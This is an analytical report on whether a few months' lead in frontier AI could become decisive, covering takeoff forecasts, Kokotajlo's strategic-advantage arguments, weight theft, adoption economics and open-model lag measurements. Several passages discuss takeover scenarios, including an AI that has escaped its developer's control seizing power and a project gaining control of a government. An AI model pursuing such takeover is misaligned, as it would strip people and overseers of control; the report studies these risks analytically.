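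The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, has a much shorter lead. A Chinese developer is about two months behind when the leading American company has to decide whether to pause. In one ending the company races on to protect its lead, and in the other it slows down to build a safer system. *Takeoff Forecast*, by two of the scenario's writers (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), explains the scenario's speed by estimating how much faster a company would improve its AI software with AI's help than with people alone.

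| What the leader's AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best programmers, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5x |
| Match the best AI researchers in the same way | August 2027 | 25x |
| Far surpass the best AI researchers | November 2027 | 250x |
| Far surpass people at every intellectual task | December 2027 | 2,000x |

When the leader reached superintelligence in December, a rival two months behind would be at the leader's October level and would not yet have AI that far surpassed human researchers.

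The forecast is very uncertain. Even assuming the first stage arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range for superintelligence of June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and replaced the forecast with a new model.

Progress has sped up in recent years, but by far less than these factors. At ten times the present rate, a four-month lead would equal about 50 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 5. That is two and a half times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in a year is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show whether a further rise of ten or a hundred times is coming. The trend therefore gives the first premise some support, but there is no evidence yet of acceleration as large as the argument needs.

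### Hoarding ideas while using everyone else's

A common reply to Bostrom is that AI will probably advance gradually across many projects, and that no single project could invent more than the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that progress might be gradual, but estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world even if AI resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

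He first asked how large a lead would have been decisive in the past. He used the chess Elo scale, on which a player with 400 more points than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had likewise made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster.

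He then explained how a project might get that far ahead. Each project can use all public ideas plus the private ones it has discovered itself. Because public research helps every project equally, the leader only needs more private ideas than any other project, not more ideas than the rest of the world combined.

A leader can't keep its ideas to itself forever, because ideas leak, spies steal them and customers learn from products. Kokotajlo thought that these ways of spreading ideas would speed up much less than research, since the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but didn't test its first bomb until four years after the United States. He also thought that investors or a government could fund a project for years even if it didn't sell its best work. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit when he wrote.

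In Kokotajlo's story, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks reduce the lead to six months. He wrote that six months would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his multipliers give 5 to 50 years. If 30 years is the threshold, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution.

### The clock-time objection

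In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later acknowledged a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many private ideas to stay one year ahead.

He compared two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if one car entered three seconds after the other, it stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The follower speeds up at the same moment as the leader, so it needs much less time to cover the distance between them.

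In this invented example, the leader starts 100 ideas ahead. Each year it gains 90 public ideas and 10 of its own, while the follower gains the same 90 and nine of its own. The table shows their positions a year later, first at these rates and then with two kinds of speed-up.

| What speeds up | Leader's new ideas | Follower's new ideas | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 99 | 101 | 12 months |
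| All research, tenfold | 1,000 | 990 | 110 | 1.3 months |
| Only the leader's own research, tenfold | 190 | 99 | 191 | 23 months |

When all research speeds up, the leader has slightly more private ideas than before but loses almost all of its lead in time. When only the leader's research speeds up, the lead nearly doubles, at least until the follower gets a similar boost. The dispute is therefore about how much of the speedup stays private.

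One reader replied to the review that the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas, not in time. Kokotajlo thought this might be right, and his original argument already assumed that a leader needs fewer months when progress is faster. In the second row, a tenfold speed-up reduces the lead from a year to 1.3 months and the lead needed for dominance from 30 years to three. The leader goes from having about a thirtieth of the lead it needs to having about a twenty-seventh, so a shared acceleration hardly changes its chances.

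Another reader returned to leaks and spying, suggesting that they may not keep up with research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. He also suggested, without giving a calculation, that one company might make 30% of the strategically important progress rather than 10%, and guessed that this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

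The comparison with a wind may also fit AI less well than science in general. Mertens and colleagues found that most of the performance of frontier models came from compute, and a company's chips help only that company and those it rents them to. If the leader uses ten times as many chips to run unreleased AI researchers, much of the resulting progress will be private. But if progress depends mostly on chips, secret ideas alone will not leave a follower behind, so this argument implies that a lead in compute matters more than a lead of a few months.

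### Can a follower copy or steal in time?

The most direct evidence on this premise comes from 2025 and 2026, and so far it favours the followers. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Epoch AI's lag figures also suggest that Chinese developers were keeping up. However, the leaders were selling access to their models during this period, and progress was fairly steady. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might not sell access, and progress might not be steady.

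Bostrom had already suggested that copying could fail when a gap becomes too large. A laggard might be unable to use the leader's discoveries because it lacks the tools or earlier discoveries they depend on, much as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the slipstream. The leader may also get better at keeping secrets if AI systems replace its employees, since a rival cannot hire the systems away and they may have no grievances to exploit.

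Aschenbrenner himself thinks American laboratories are so poorly secured that China could easily steal their methods, which he expects to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. China might also steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If he is right, theft could erase today's lead overnight, and his argument that the lead matters holds only if the laboratories first become much more secure.

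Spying has had mixed results in the past. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country. The Soviet Union learned much from the Manhattan Project, but it still had to build the factories that made plutonium. Stolen weights are more useful than a bomb design because they work as soon as the thief has enough chips to run them. However, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. The stolen model also quickly becomes outdated. If AI progress runs at 25 times the normal pace, a two-month-old copy is missing about four years' worth of normal progress. A theft would therefore close the gap only briefly, unless the thief could keep stealing or had enough compute to keep up.

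Laboratories can keep a finished model to themselves for a while. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months, longer than the fast phase in Bostrom's example. But nobody has yet tried to withhold AI that makes research many times faster while rivals race to reproduce it.

### From better AI to lasting power

Even an enormous lead in AI does not by itself give a team power over other people. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even this increase would give the team only a modest share of world output. With a thousandfold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A company that spent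 $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the size that the billion-dollar team would reach with a 10,000-fold increase, so the required gain seems less implausible for today's largest companies than it did for a small team in 2014.

Christiano also thought a dominant company was much more likely to have its property seized than to start seizing other people's. Kokotajlo answered that the company wouldn't have to fight its government. AI would make lobbying and activism more effective, and the company might use them to gain control of the government. The two were closer on countries, as Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

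The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are a favourite example of a small group with better technology defeating an empire. Other participants in Grace's discussion objected that disease killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local people fought for the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. That answers the point about allies, but the conquests are still poor evidence of what better technology can do alone.

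Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle, because a country that is losing can still destroy its opponent's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove this threat too. Better sensors might locate every submarine, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage the warheads, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile. But the leader would have to stop nearly all of the weapons at once, and be confident of success before it tried, without being able to fully test the plan. Its rivals could also put more weapons on alert, or attack its data centres before it was ready. Bostrom expected that a powerful state might destroy a foreign AI project it could not acquire.

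In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale suggests asking what materials any proposed route to domination needs, how long someone would have to control the AI to use it, and what could counter it. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer.

A leader only a few months ahead might launch a cyberattack within days, but an attack on computers would not by itself make a nuclear-armed country permanently harmless. Building millions of interceptors and drones would require mines, factories and power stations. Bostrom noted that expanding the supply of computing hardware alone normally takes several years, though he expected superintelligence to shorten this radically. If a leader needs a year to build its weapons and the follower is four months behind, the follower will have comparable AI long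 before the weapons are finished, so the leader would also have to stay far enough ahead while building them.

A slower, economic route may be more plausible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend heavily on how much AI it can run, much as it depends on labour today. RAND has modelled such a head start. On this route, having many chips would help a country more than having a slightly newer model.

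The past two years provide little evidence about any of these routes, because no developer has had AI capable of disarming a major power and no government has tried to turn a lead of a few months into lasting control.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The closest precedent for a leader deciding whether to use such an advantage is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted a little over four years. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured threatening or launching a first strike to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it, and the arms race followed.

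It is unclear whether this was restraint or inability. A commenter in *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that America probably did have a decisive advantage and chose not to press it. Others doubt this because the bombs of the time were small by later standards, America had few of them at first, and the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942. If they are right, we can learn little from the case about how a state would behave if it could win easily.

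The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, three to eight years apart. Carl Shulman (2011) argued that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, gaps like these could let the leading power secure a monopoly with far fewer deaths than America would have caused by enforcing its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom similarly argues that leaders who would never start a nuclear war might press a button that disarmed all other countries without killing anyone.

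Bostrom lists several other reasons for people to hold back. States rarely gamble all they have for a chance of much more. Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 people out of 100 seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of them might then exclude the other 25, so each has some reason to defend the existing rules. He thinks an AI with its own goals might have none of these reasons, which makes the premise more plausible for an AI that has escaped its developer's control than for a government. Kokotajlo's main worry in 2019 was also an AI of this kind.

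Domestic politics could restrain a human leader or change who makes the decision. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project that they think is close to a takeoff. In a democracy, the engineers would then answer to officials, who would answer to voters. But voters could hold the officials to account only if the officials told them what they had and there was time to object, and a lead of a few months might end before the next election.

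Even a well-meaning leader might use its advantage in ways that rivals would regard as domination. Kokotajlo imagined a responsible project that helped the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, and Aschenbrenner wants America to underwrite a non-proliferation regime. A government that expected to lose its AI programme under either scheme might not care about the leader's good intentions. It might try to sabotage the leader, or take more risks to catch up.

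Rivals may act on the fear of a decisive lead whether or not one is possible. Aschenbrenner concludes that arms control would be very unstable, because each side would be tempted to break the agreement and race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo now favours the opposite approach. *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with co-authors and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, proposes that America and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race.

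## The view that use matters more than the frontier

People who think followers catch up cheaply and people who fear a decisive lead both judge the contest by who has the most capable model. A third group looks instead at how many people and organisations use AI well. Much of its evidence comes from economic history.

### How America overtook Britain

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the first and second Industrial Revolutions and the later rivalry between America and Japan in information technology. He said on a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, that he had looked to these cases for lessons about AI and found that they contradicted the usual view that the country that dominates invention in the newest industries pulls ahead. His own explanation concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which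 nearly every industry can use. He told China Leadership Monitor, in *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users".

Ding's clearest case is the second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the new science-based chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914. Britain had invented the first process for making cheap steel and many of the early machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal to shape. Yet by 1913 American workers produced more per hour than British or German ones. American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to Chang Che's account of Ding in the New Yorker.

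Ding attributes America's rise largely to how widely its manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Government armouries first used specialised machines to make musket parts that would fit any gun of the same model. Sewing machine makers adopted the same methods, then bicycle makers, then car makers. Toolmakers could sell similar lathes and milling machines to all of them, so each industry that adopted the method made it cheaper for the next. Productivity rose across much of manufacturing, whereas Germany's chemists mainly helped a few industries.

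The method spread because American colleges and technical schools trained plenty of ordinary mechanical engineers. The profession also agreed on common standards for screws and other parts, so mechanics could take their skills from one factory to another. The spread took around half a century, and Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, seven months, is about 1% of that.

On the ECIPE podcast, Ding limited his claim to economic leadership through productivity and did not offer it as a full account of what makes a great power, so it does not address Bostrom's worry about a sudden technological advantage. He also relies on only three cases, and America had other advantages, including a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources. Americans could buy or copy British and German inventions, but an AI company can refuse to sell its best model to foreigners. Open-weight models make such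 a refusal less damaging, but only up to the level those models have reached.

### Why adoption takes years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think that AI will spread slowly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare it to electricity and expect profound effects, but over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four steps in their account. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. A better model speeds up the first step but may do little for the last. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from delaying an upgrade is obvious.

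The two also distinguish making a model available from getting people to use it. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan cited an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If the same share of workers used it, the average user among them spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week with it.

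These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and programming has since changed quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made Claude Code, its programming agent, generally available in May 2025. Organisations do not spend that much on something they have barely adopted. Programming may be a special case, because a programmer can install the tool without waiting for anyone else and automatic tests catch many of its mistakes, while a hospital must consider liability, regulators and patients. The growth of coding agents is therefore evidence against the claim that adoption is slow everywhere, but weaker evidence against slow adoption in medicine or law.

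Narayanan and Kapoor say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. This is consistent, but it means benchmark results cannot test the thesis. A better test would be whether hours of use and output per worker rise sharply in occupations with many outside obstacles.

If adoption is slow, a simple sum shows how it could cancel a lead at the frontier:

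lead in use = lead at the frontier + follower's adoption delay − leader's adoption delay

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead but takes 24 months to put a new model to work, while the follower takes 12. The follower will be using that level of AI five months before the leader. If the leader instead needs one month and the follower still needs 12, the lead grows to 18 months. Adoption delays probably vary by years between countries and industries, so they could easily matter more than the frontier lag. This calculation leaves out how many people use the model and how well they use it, which Ding would consider at least as important.

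Kyle Dotterrer, an American army captain writing in a personal capacity, makes a military version of this argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks that ideas in AI now spread within months or even weeks, so the advantage goes to whichever armed forces put them to use fastest. The Department of Defense has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This is hard when a ship or forward base has no reliable connection to a data centre, because engineers then have to make the model run on whatever hardware is there. Dotterrer was in the first group of officers the army trained for this work, and he reports that the programme's graduates are promoted less often than other officers.

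Dotterrer also believes that China's institutions are built to move civilian technology into military use quickly. He describes how the system is meant to work but doesn't measure how long China's forces take to field a new model. Ding, however, has argued that China's economy is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Qian warns that people who claim China has advantages in AI often mistake government ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole country. Even people who agree that use matters most therefore have little basis for saying who is winning.

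### When a few users are enough

Some uses of AI can have large effects even if few people adopt them. A dozen people with a model that finds unknown security flaws could break into a great many computers before most businesses had tried it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) base their argument about jobs on slow adoption, but they accept that an attacker does not have to go through that process to cause harm. For misuse, they ask whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They would rather strengthen society's defences than try to stop the technology from spreading, partly because rival states can match the frontier within months.

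They think a short lead still has some value, because testing models before release, if companies do it well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Defenders need that time because an attacker can succeed with one working method, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, which could matter a great deal to a software company with a flaw to fix but hardly at all to a bank deciding how to reorganise its lending.

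AI research is another use that needs few users. A laboratory can use a new model for research the day it finishes training, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor differ most here from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which most of the important progress happens inside one company. They do not expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, because better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the system. But they concede in a footnote to their 2025 restatement that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

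AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of capability will produce sudden effects, since businesses would still need new products and ways of working. That is a good reason to doubt that the economy would change overnight, but a weaker reason for a government to relax, because an army or intelligence service might need only one laboratory's model and a small staff to gain an advantage over a rival.

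### Whether it pays to go first

Business researchers have studied for decades whether companies benefit from being first. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three main ways for a pioneer to stay ahead. It can learn faster than its rivals and protect what it learns, secure scarce resources before they do, or keep customers who find it costly or risky to change supplier. Pioneers also have handicaps. Rivals copy their work, the technology or customers' needs may change, and a company that has invested heavily in one approach may be slow to abandon it.

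*Pioneer Advantage* (Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, 1993) examines how often pioneers keep their lead. Many earlier studies had relied on surviving companies to say whether they were pioneers, which left out pioneers that had failed and counted some successful latecomers as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through accounts written at the time. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and only 11% still led their categories, with an average market share of 10%. Companies that took the lead early in a market's growth had an average share of 28% and a failure rate of 8%, even though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

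AI programming agents fit this pattern so far. Cognition showed its agent Devin in March 2024, but Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with the first agent that worked really well as a product, which came more than a year later. The 13 years are a poor basis for a forecast, though, because most of Golder and Tellis's categories were consumer goods that changed slowly. The result also depends on how one defines the market, since Anthropic was late to chatbots but early to useful coding agents.

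Switching costs are probably the pioneer's most debated advantage in AI. Many rivals accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. The programming tool Cursor offers models from several developers. But a company that has built a product on one model has learned where that model fails and how to word instructions for it, and some of that knowledge is useless with another model.

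*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period theoretical model of this kind of lock-in. In the first period, a developer chooses its price and how openly it shares the tools and information that help customers adapt its AI model. A customer builds an application with it, and a competitor arrives in the second period. The more the customer has used the first developer's model, the less it costs to keep adapting it. The developer's best strategy depends on how much past use lowers that cost.

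| How much customers learn from use | Price | Openness | What happens when the competitor arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Full | The customer leaves |
| More | High | Restricted | The customer stays |
| A great deal | Low | Partial, but greater | The customer stays |

Openness falls and then rises because shared tools also make the competitor's model easier to adopt. With weak learning, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it earns what it can first. With very strong learning, it can afford a low price because the experience customers gain will keep them later. The developer finds it harder to keep customers who can take their experience to another model. But Xu and colleagues assume that the quality of the underlying model stays fixed, so their theory cannot be used to estimate how much better or cheaper a rival must become in a market where quality changes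 every few months.

A hypothetical company pays $1 million a year for a leading model and could get an equally good one for $300,000. If moving and retesting its product costs $300,000, the switch pays for itself in about five months. In the recent period that Cloutier and colleagues studied, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, so about three more would appear before the company broke even. One of them might be good or cheap enough to make the company regret switching. Frequent releases may therefore discourage switching even when each lead is short.

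Data from use can help a model's developer directly, as well as the customer. When programmers accept or reject an agent's suggestions, they produce evidence about which suggestions work, and whoever collects that evidence can use it to improve the product. If the programmers work inside another company's application, that company sees what they accept, even if the developer doesn't, and may use the evidence to make several developers' models work better.

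Reputation matters because buyers cannot easily judge a model before they rely on it. A company that has had good results with Claude may stay with it because switching is risky. The same caution makes it hard for a cheap newcomer to win customers with a benchmark score.

Scale helps because a developer can spread the cost of training over more customers and spend the income on scarce chips. RAND's model of a head start includes a similar feedback, in which more use leads to greater capability. But a pioneer without customers gets no such benefit. Free riding by rivals also reduces a pioneer's advantage. Competitors copied OpenAI's reasoning models and benefited from its work in teaching the public what a chatbot is for.

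### What customers paid for in 2025 and 2026

The revenue figures strongly favour the American leaders. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion, and 80,000 Hours estimated that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. These numbers are rough because several of the companies are private, and annualised revenue is usually an unaudited figure for a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. A company whose monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $5 billion over a year could report $60 billion in annualised revenue after collecting only about $36 billion. SemiAnalysis, where Cloutier and colleagues work, sells financial estimates of these companies, so it has an interest in presenting its numbers as reliable.

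Chinese developers were seven months behind in capability on average and perhaps tenfold behind in revenue. Even a large error in the revenue estimate would leave a wide gap. Either customers pay much more for models that are a few months ahead, or something else explains most of the difference in revenue.

Followers are in a much better position when measured by use. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. According to Cloutier and colleagues, that was twice what OpenAI's service for programmers had handled at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' relative size, because the dates are months apart and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, counted more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Xu and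 colleagues. This shows that many people adapt Qwen, but it doesn't measure how many people use the variants.

Heavy use can also bring in little money. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $7 billion a year. To earn $65 billion from the same traffic, a company would have to charge about $4.45 per million. When Fireworks runs a Chinese model whose weights are free, the customer pays Fireworks, and the model's developer may get nothing. Open models are therefore used more than their developers' revenue suggests.

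OpenRouter, a service that sends programmers' requests to models from many companies, publishes their shares of its traffic. Journalists often quote these shares because few companies publish comparable data. But programmers choose OpenRouter largely because it makes it easy to compare and switch models, so its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. Its figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and large companies that buy from an AI developer or through a cloud provider. A rising share for Chinese models on OpenRouter would be good evidence that some programmers are switching, but not that the whole market is.

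DeepSeek's R1 was nearly equal to the leading models at a much lower price, which should have tested customers' loyalty. It frightened investors in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, though the fright clearly did not stop American companies' revenue from growing. Cloutier and colleagues take the open models of 2026 more seriously. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, at a fraction of the price. Kimi K3 may even beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the group's own set of benchmarks. The group still uses Fable for daily work because they find its surrounding products better and don't think benchmarks measure real work well.

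One firm's habits are weak evidence, but Anthropic's sales are consistent with them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the same researchers' tests in under five months, and Anthropic's revenue was still very large four months after that. But by then Anthropic was selling better models. Customers who stayed may have been paying for the newest model, and so for a lead of a few months, rather than turning down an equal product at a lower price.

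In a growing market, total revenue also hides switching between models. If businesses move their simple tasks to cheap models and give Claude harder ones, Anthropic's sales can rise while its share of the work falls. Measuring this would require records of what the same customers spent before and after a cheaper model came out, and which tasks they used each model for.

### First, best or easiest to reach

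Cloutier and colleagues note that while OpenAI and Google were competing over reasoning models, Anthropic concentrated on programming rather than trying to top the leaderboards. Being first therefore does not explain its success. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests, but users found Anthropic's combination of model and software more reliable. This suggests that a developer can earn more by being best at one valuable task than by having the highest average score.

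It may still have needed a model close to the frontier. A coding agent that fails at one step in 20 has less than an 8% chance of completing a 50-step job. At one failure in 100, the chance is about 60%. A small improvement in the model can therefore turn an agent that nobody would pay for into one that many people would, and a follower a few months behind might not yet have a model reliable enough for the most valuable jobs. If this explanation is right, use is harder to separate from frontier capability than people in the debate suggest.

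Distribution, meaning how easily a product reaches people, has its own effect on use. ChatGPT's users mostly ignored its reasoning models until GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to reason, and use then rose dramatically. OpenAI had changed both the model and the default, and people who had never picked a reasoning model from a menu started using one. Meta can show a new model to its apps' users, as it did with Muse Spark in 2026. That gets people to try the model but does not show that they would pay for it.

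The revenue data cannot separate these explanations, because the companies with the best models also tend to have the most chips, the best-known products and the easiest access to rich customers. Chinese companies may earn less partly because more of their sales are in a market where businesses pay less for software, or because some Western customers do not trust them with data. Using their models through American hosts such as Fireworks removes some of that worry. A company like Cursor could test the effect of a newer model more directly by randomly assigning customers an older or a newer model in the same product at the same price and recording who kept paying.

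## How far behind followers are, by different measures

Published estimates of how far followers trailed the frontier in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. At the rate OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing models, that is a gap of about one to six releases. The estimates differ partly because they measure the gap in different ways, and partly because followers are further behind in some skills than in others.

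Two government institutes run their own tests. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model was similar overall to one OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking.

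Others work from published scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to calculate the average lag of open-weight models since 2023, and it repeated the calculation for the first five months of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index instead. Another 2026 comparison measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks.

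| Source and date | Models compared | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and best closed, 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, averaged over levels of capability | 3.5 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open and best closed, January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule (8 points) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Best open and best closed | Time to reach the same score | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
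| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Nine benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
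| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models and the frontier | Not stated | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated | 6–7 months |

The last two figures come from Tom's Hardware, which does not describe the methods behind them. The six-month figure presumably means that GLM-5.3 performs like a model six or seven months older than Opus 5.5. It cannot be the time Zhipu took to match Opus 5.5, because Opus 5.5 is newer than GLM-5.3.

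Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models is longer than either of its averages for open-weight models, partly because the best open models often came from outside China until the summer of 2024. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, but that range comes from other organisations' data, so it is not a separate measurement.

### What counts as catching up

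For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag is the number of days between those two dates. To test significance, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with an earlier leading model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

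This leniency is why the 8-point gap is larger than the 5 points of progress normally made in four months. On average, the open models were still about 3 points behind the old leaders they were counted as matching. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that trails by 1.64 standard errors will come out ahead in 5% of resamples. A standard error of about 1.8 points in the difference between two models would therefore explain the whole 3-point shortfall. An error of that size is plausible because Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159, although errors that affect both models partly cancel out.

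The choice of starting date matters even more. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5 but not the Google model that had taken the lead from GPT-5 in November 2025. The next table shows Kimi K2.6's lag on its release date, calculated in three ways from the scores and dates in Epoch AI's table of models.

| Rule | Old leader that Kimi K2.6 matches | Months behind |
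|---|---|---|
| Count from the old leader's release | GPT-5 (150.0), released 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| Count from the day the old leader lost the lead | GPT-5, overtaken 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| The same, but allow a deficit of 3 points | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), overtaken 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |

The frontier moves in jumps, so a follower just below GPT-5 is eight months behind and one just above it is five months behind. This explains much of the apparent conflict between CAISI and Epoch AI. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and gave GPT-5's age, eight months, as the lag. Epoch AI counts from the day GPT-5 lost the lead, which would make the lag about five months. If V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, its true lag could be anywhere between the two, because nobody can measure its capability precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below GPT-5.

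The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Under the strict version of Epoch AI's rule, Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when it came out on 27 January. By 6 April, when it was still the best open model on the index, it was eight months behind. Epoch AI averages the lag over all those days, while yaroslavvb measures it only on the day an open model sets a new record, when the lag is shortest.

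Epoch AI's two studies estimated the open-weight lag at three months and later four, but this difference does not establish that the lag grew. The 90% range for the earlier figure was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two studies average in different ways over very different lengths of time. The lag also varied widely around the earlier average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was for a time statistically level with the best closed model.

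### Tests that followers train for

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found a gap of eight months, using tests it chose before it saw the results, including some that nobody outside CAISI could have trained on. Here are some of CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
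|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics competition) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
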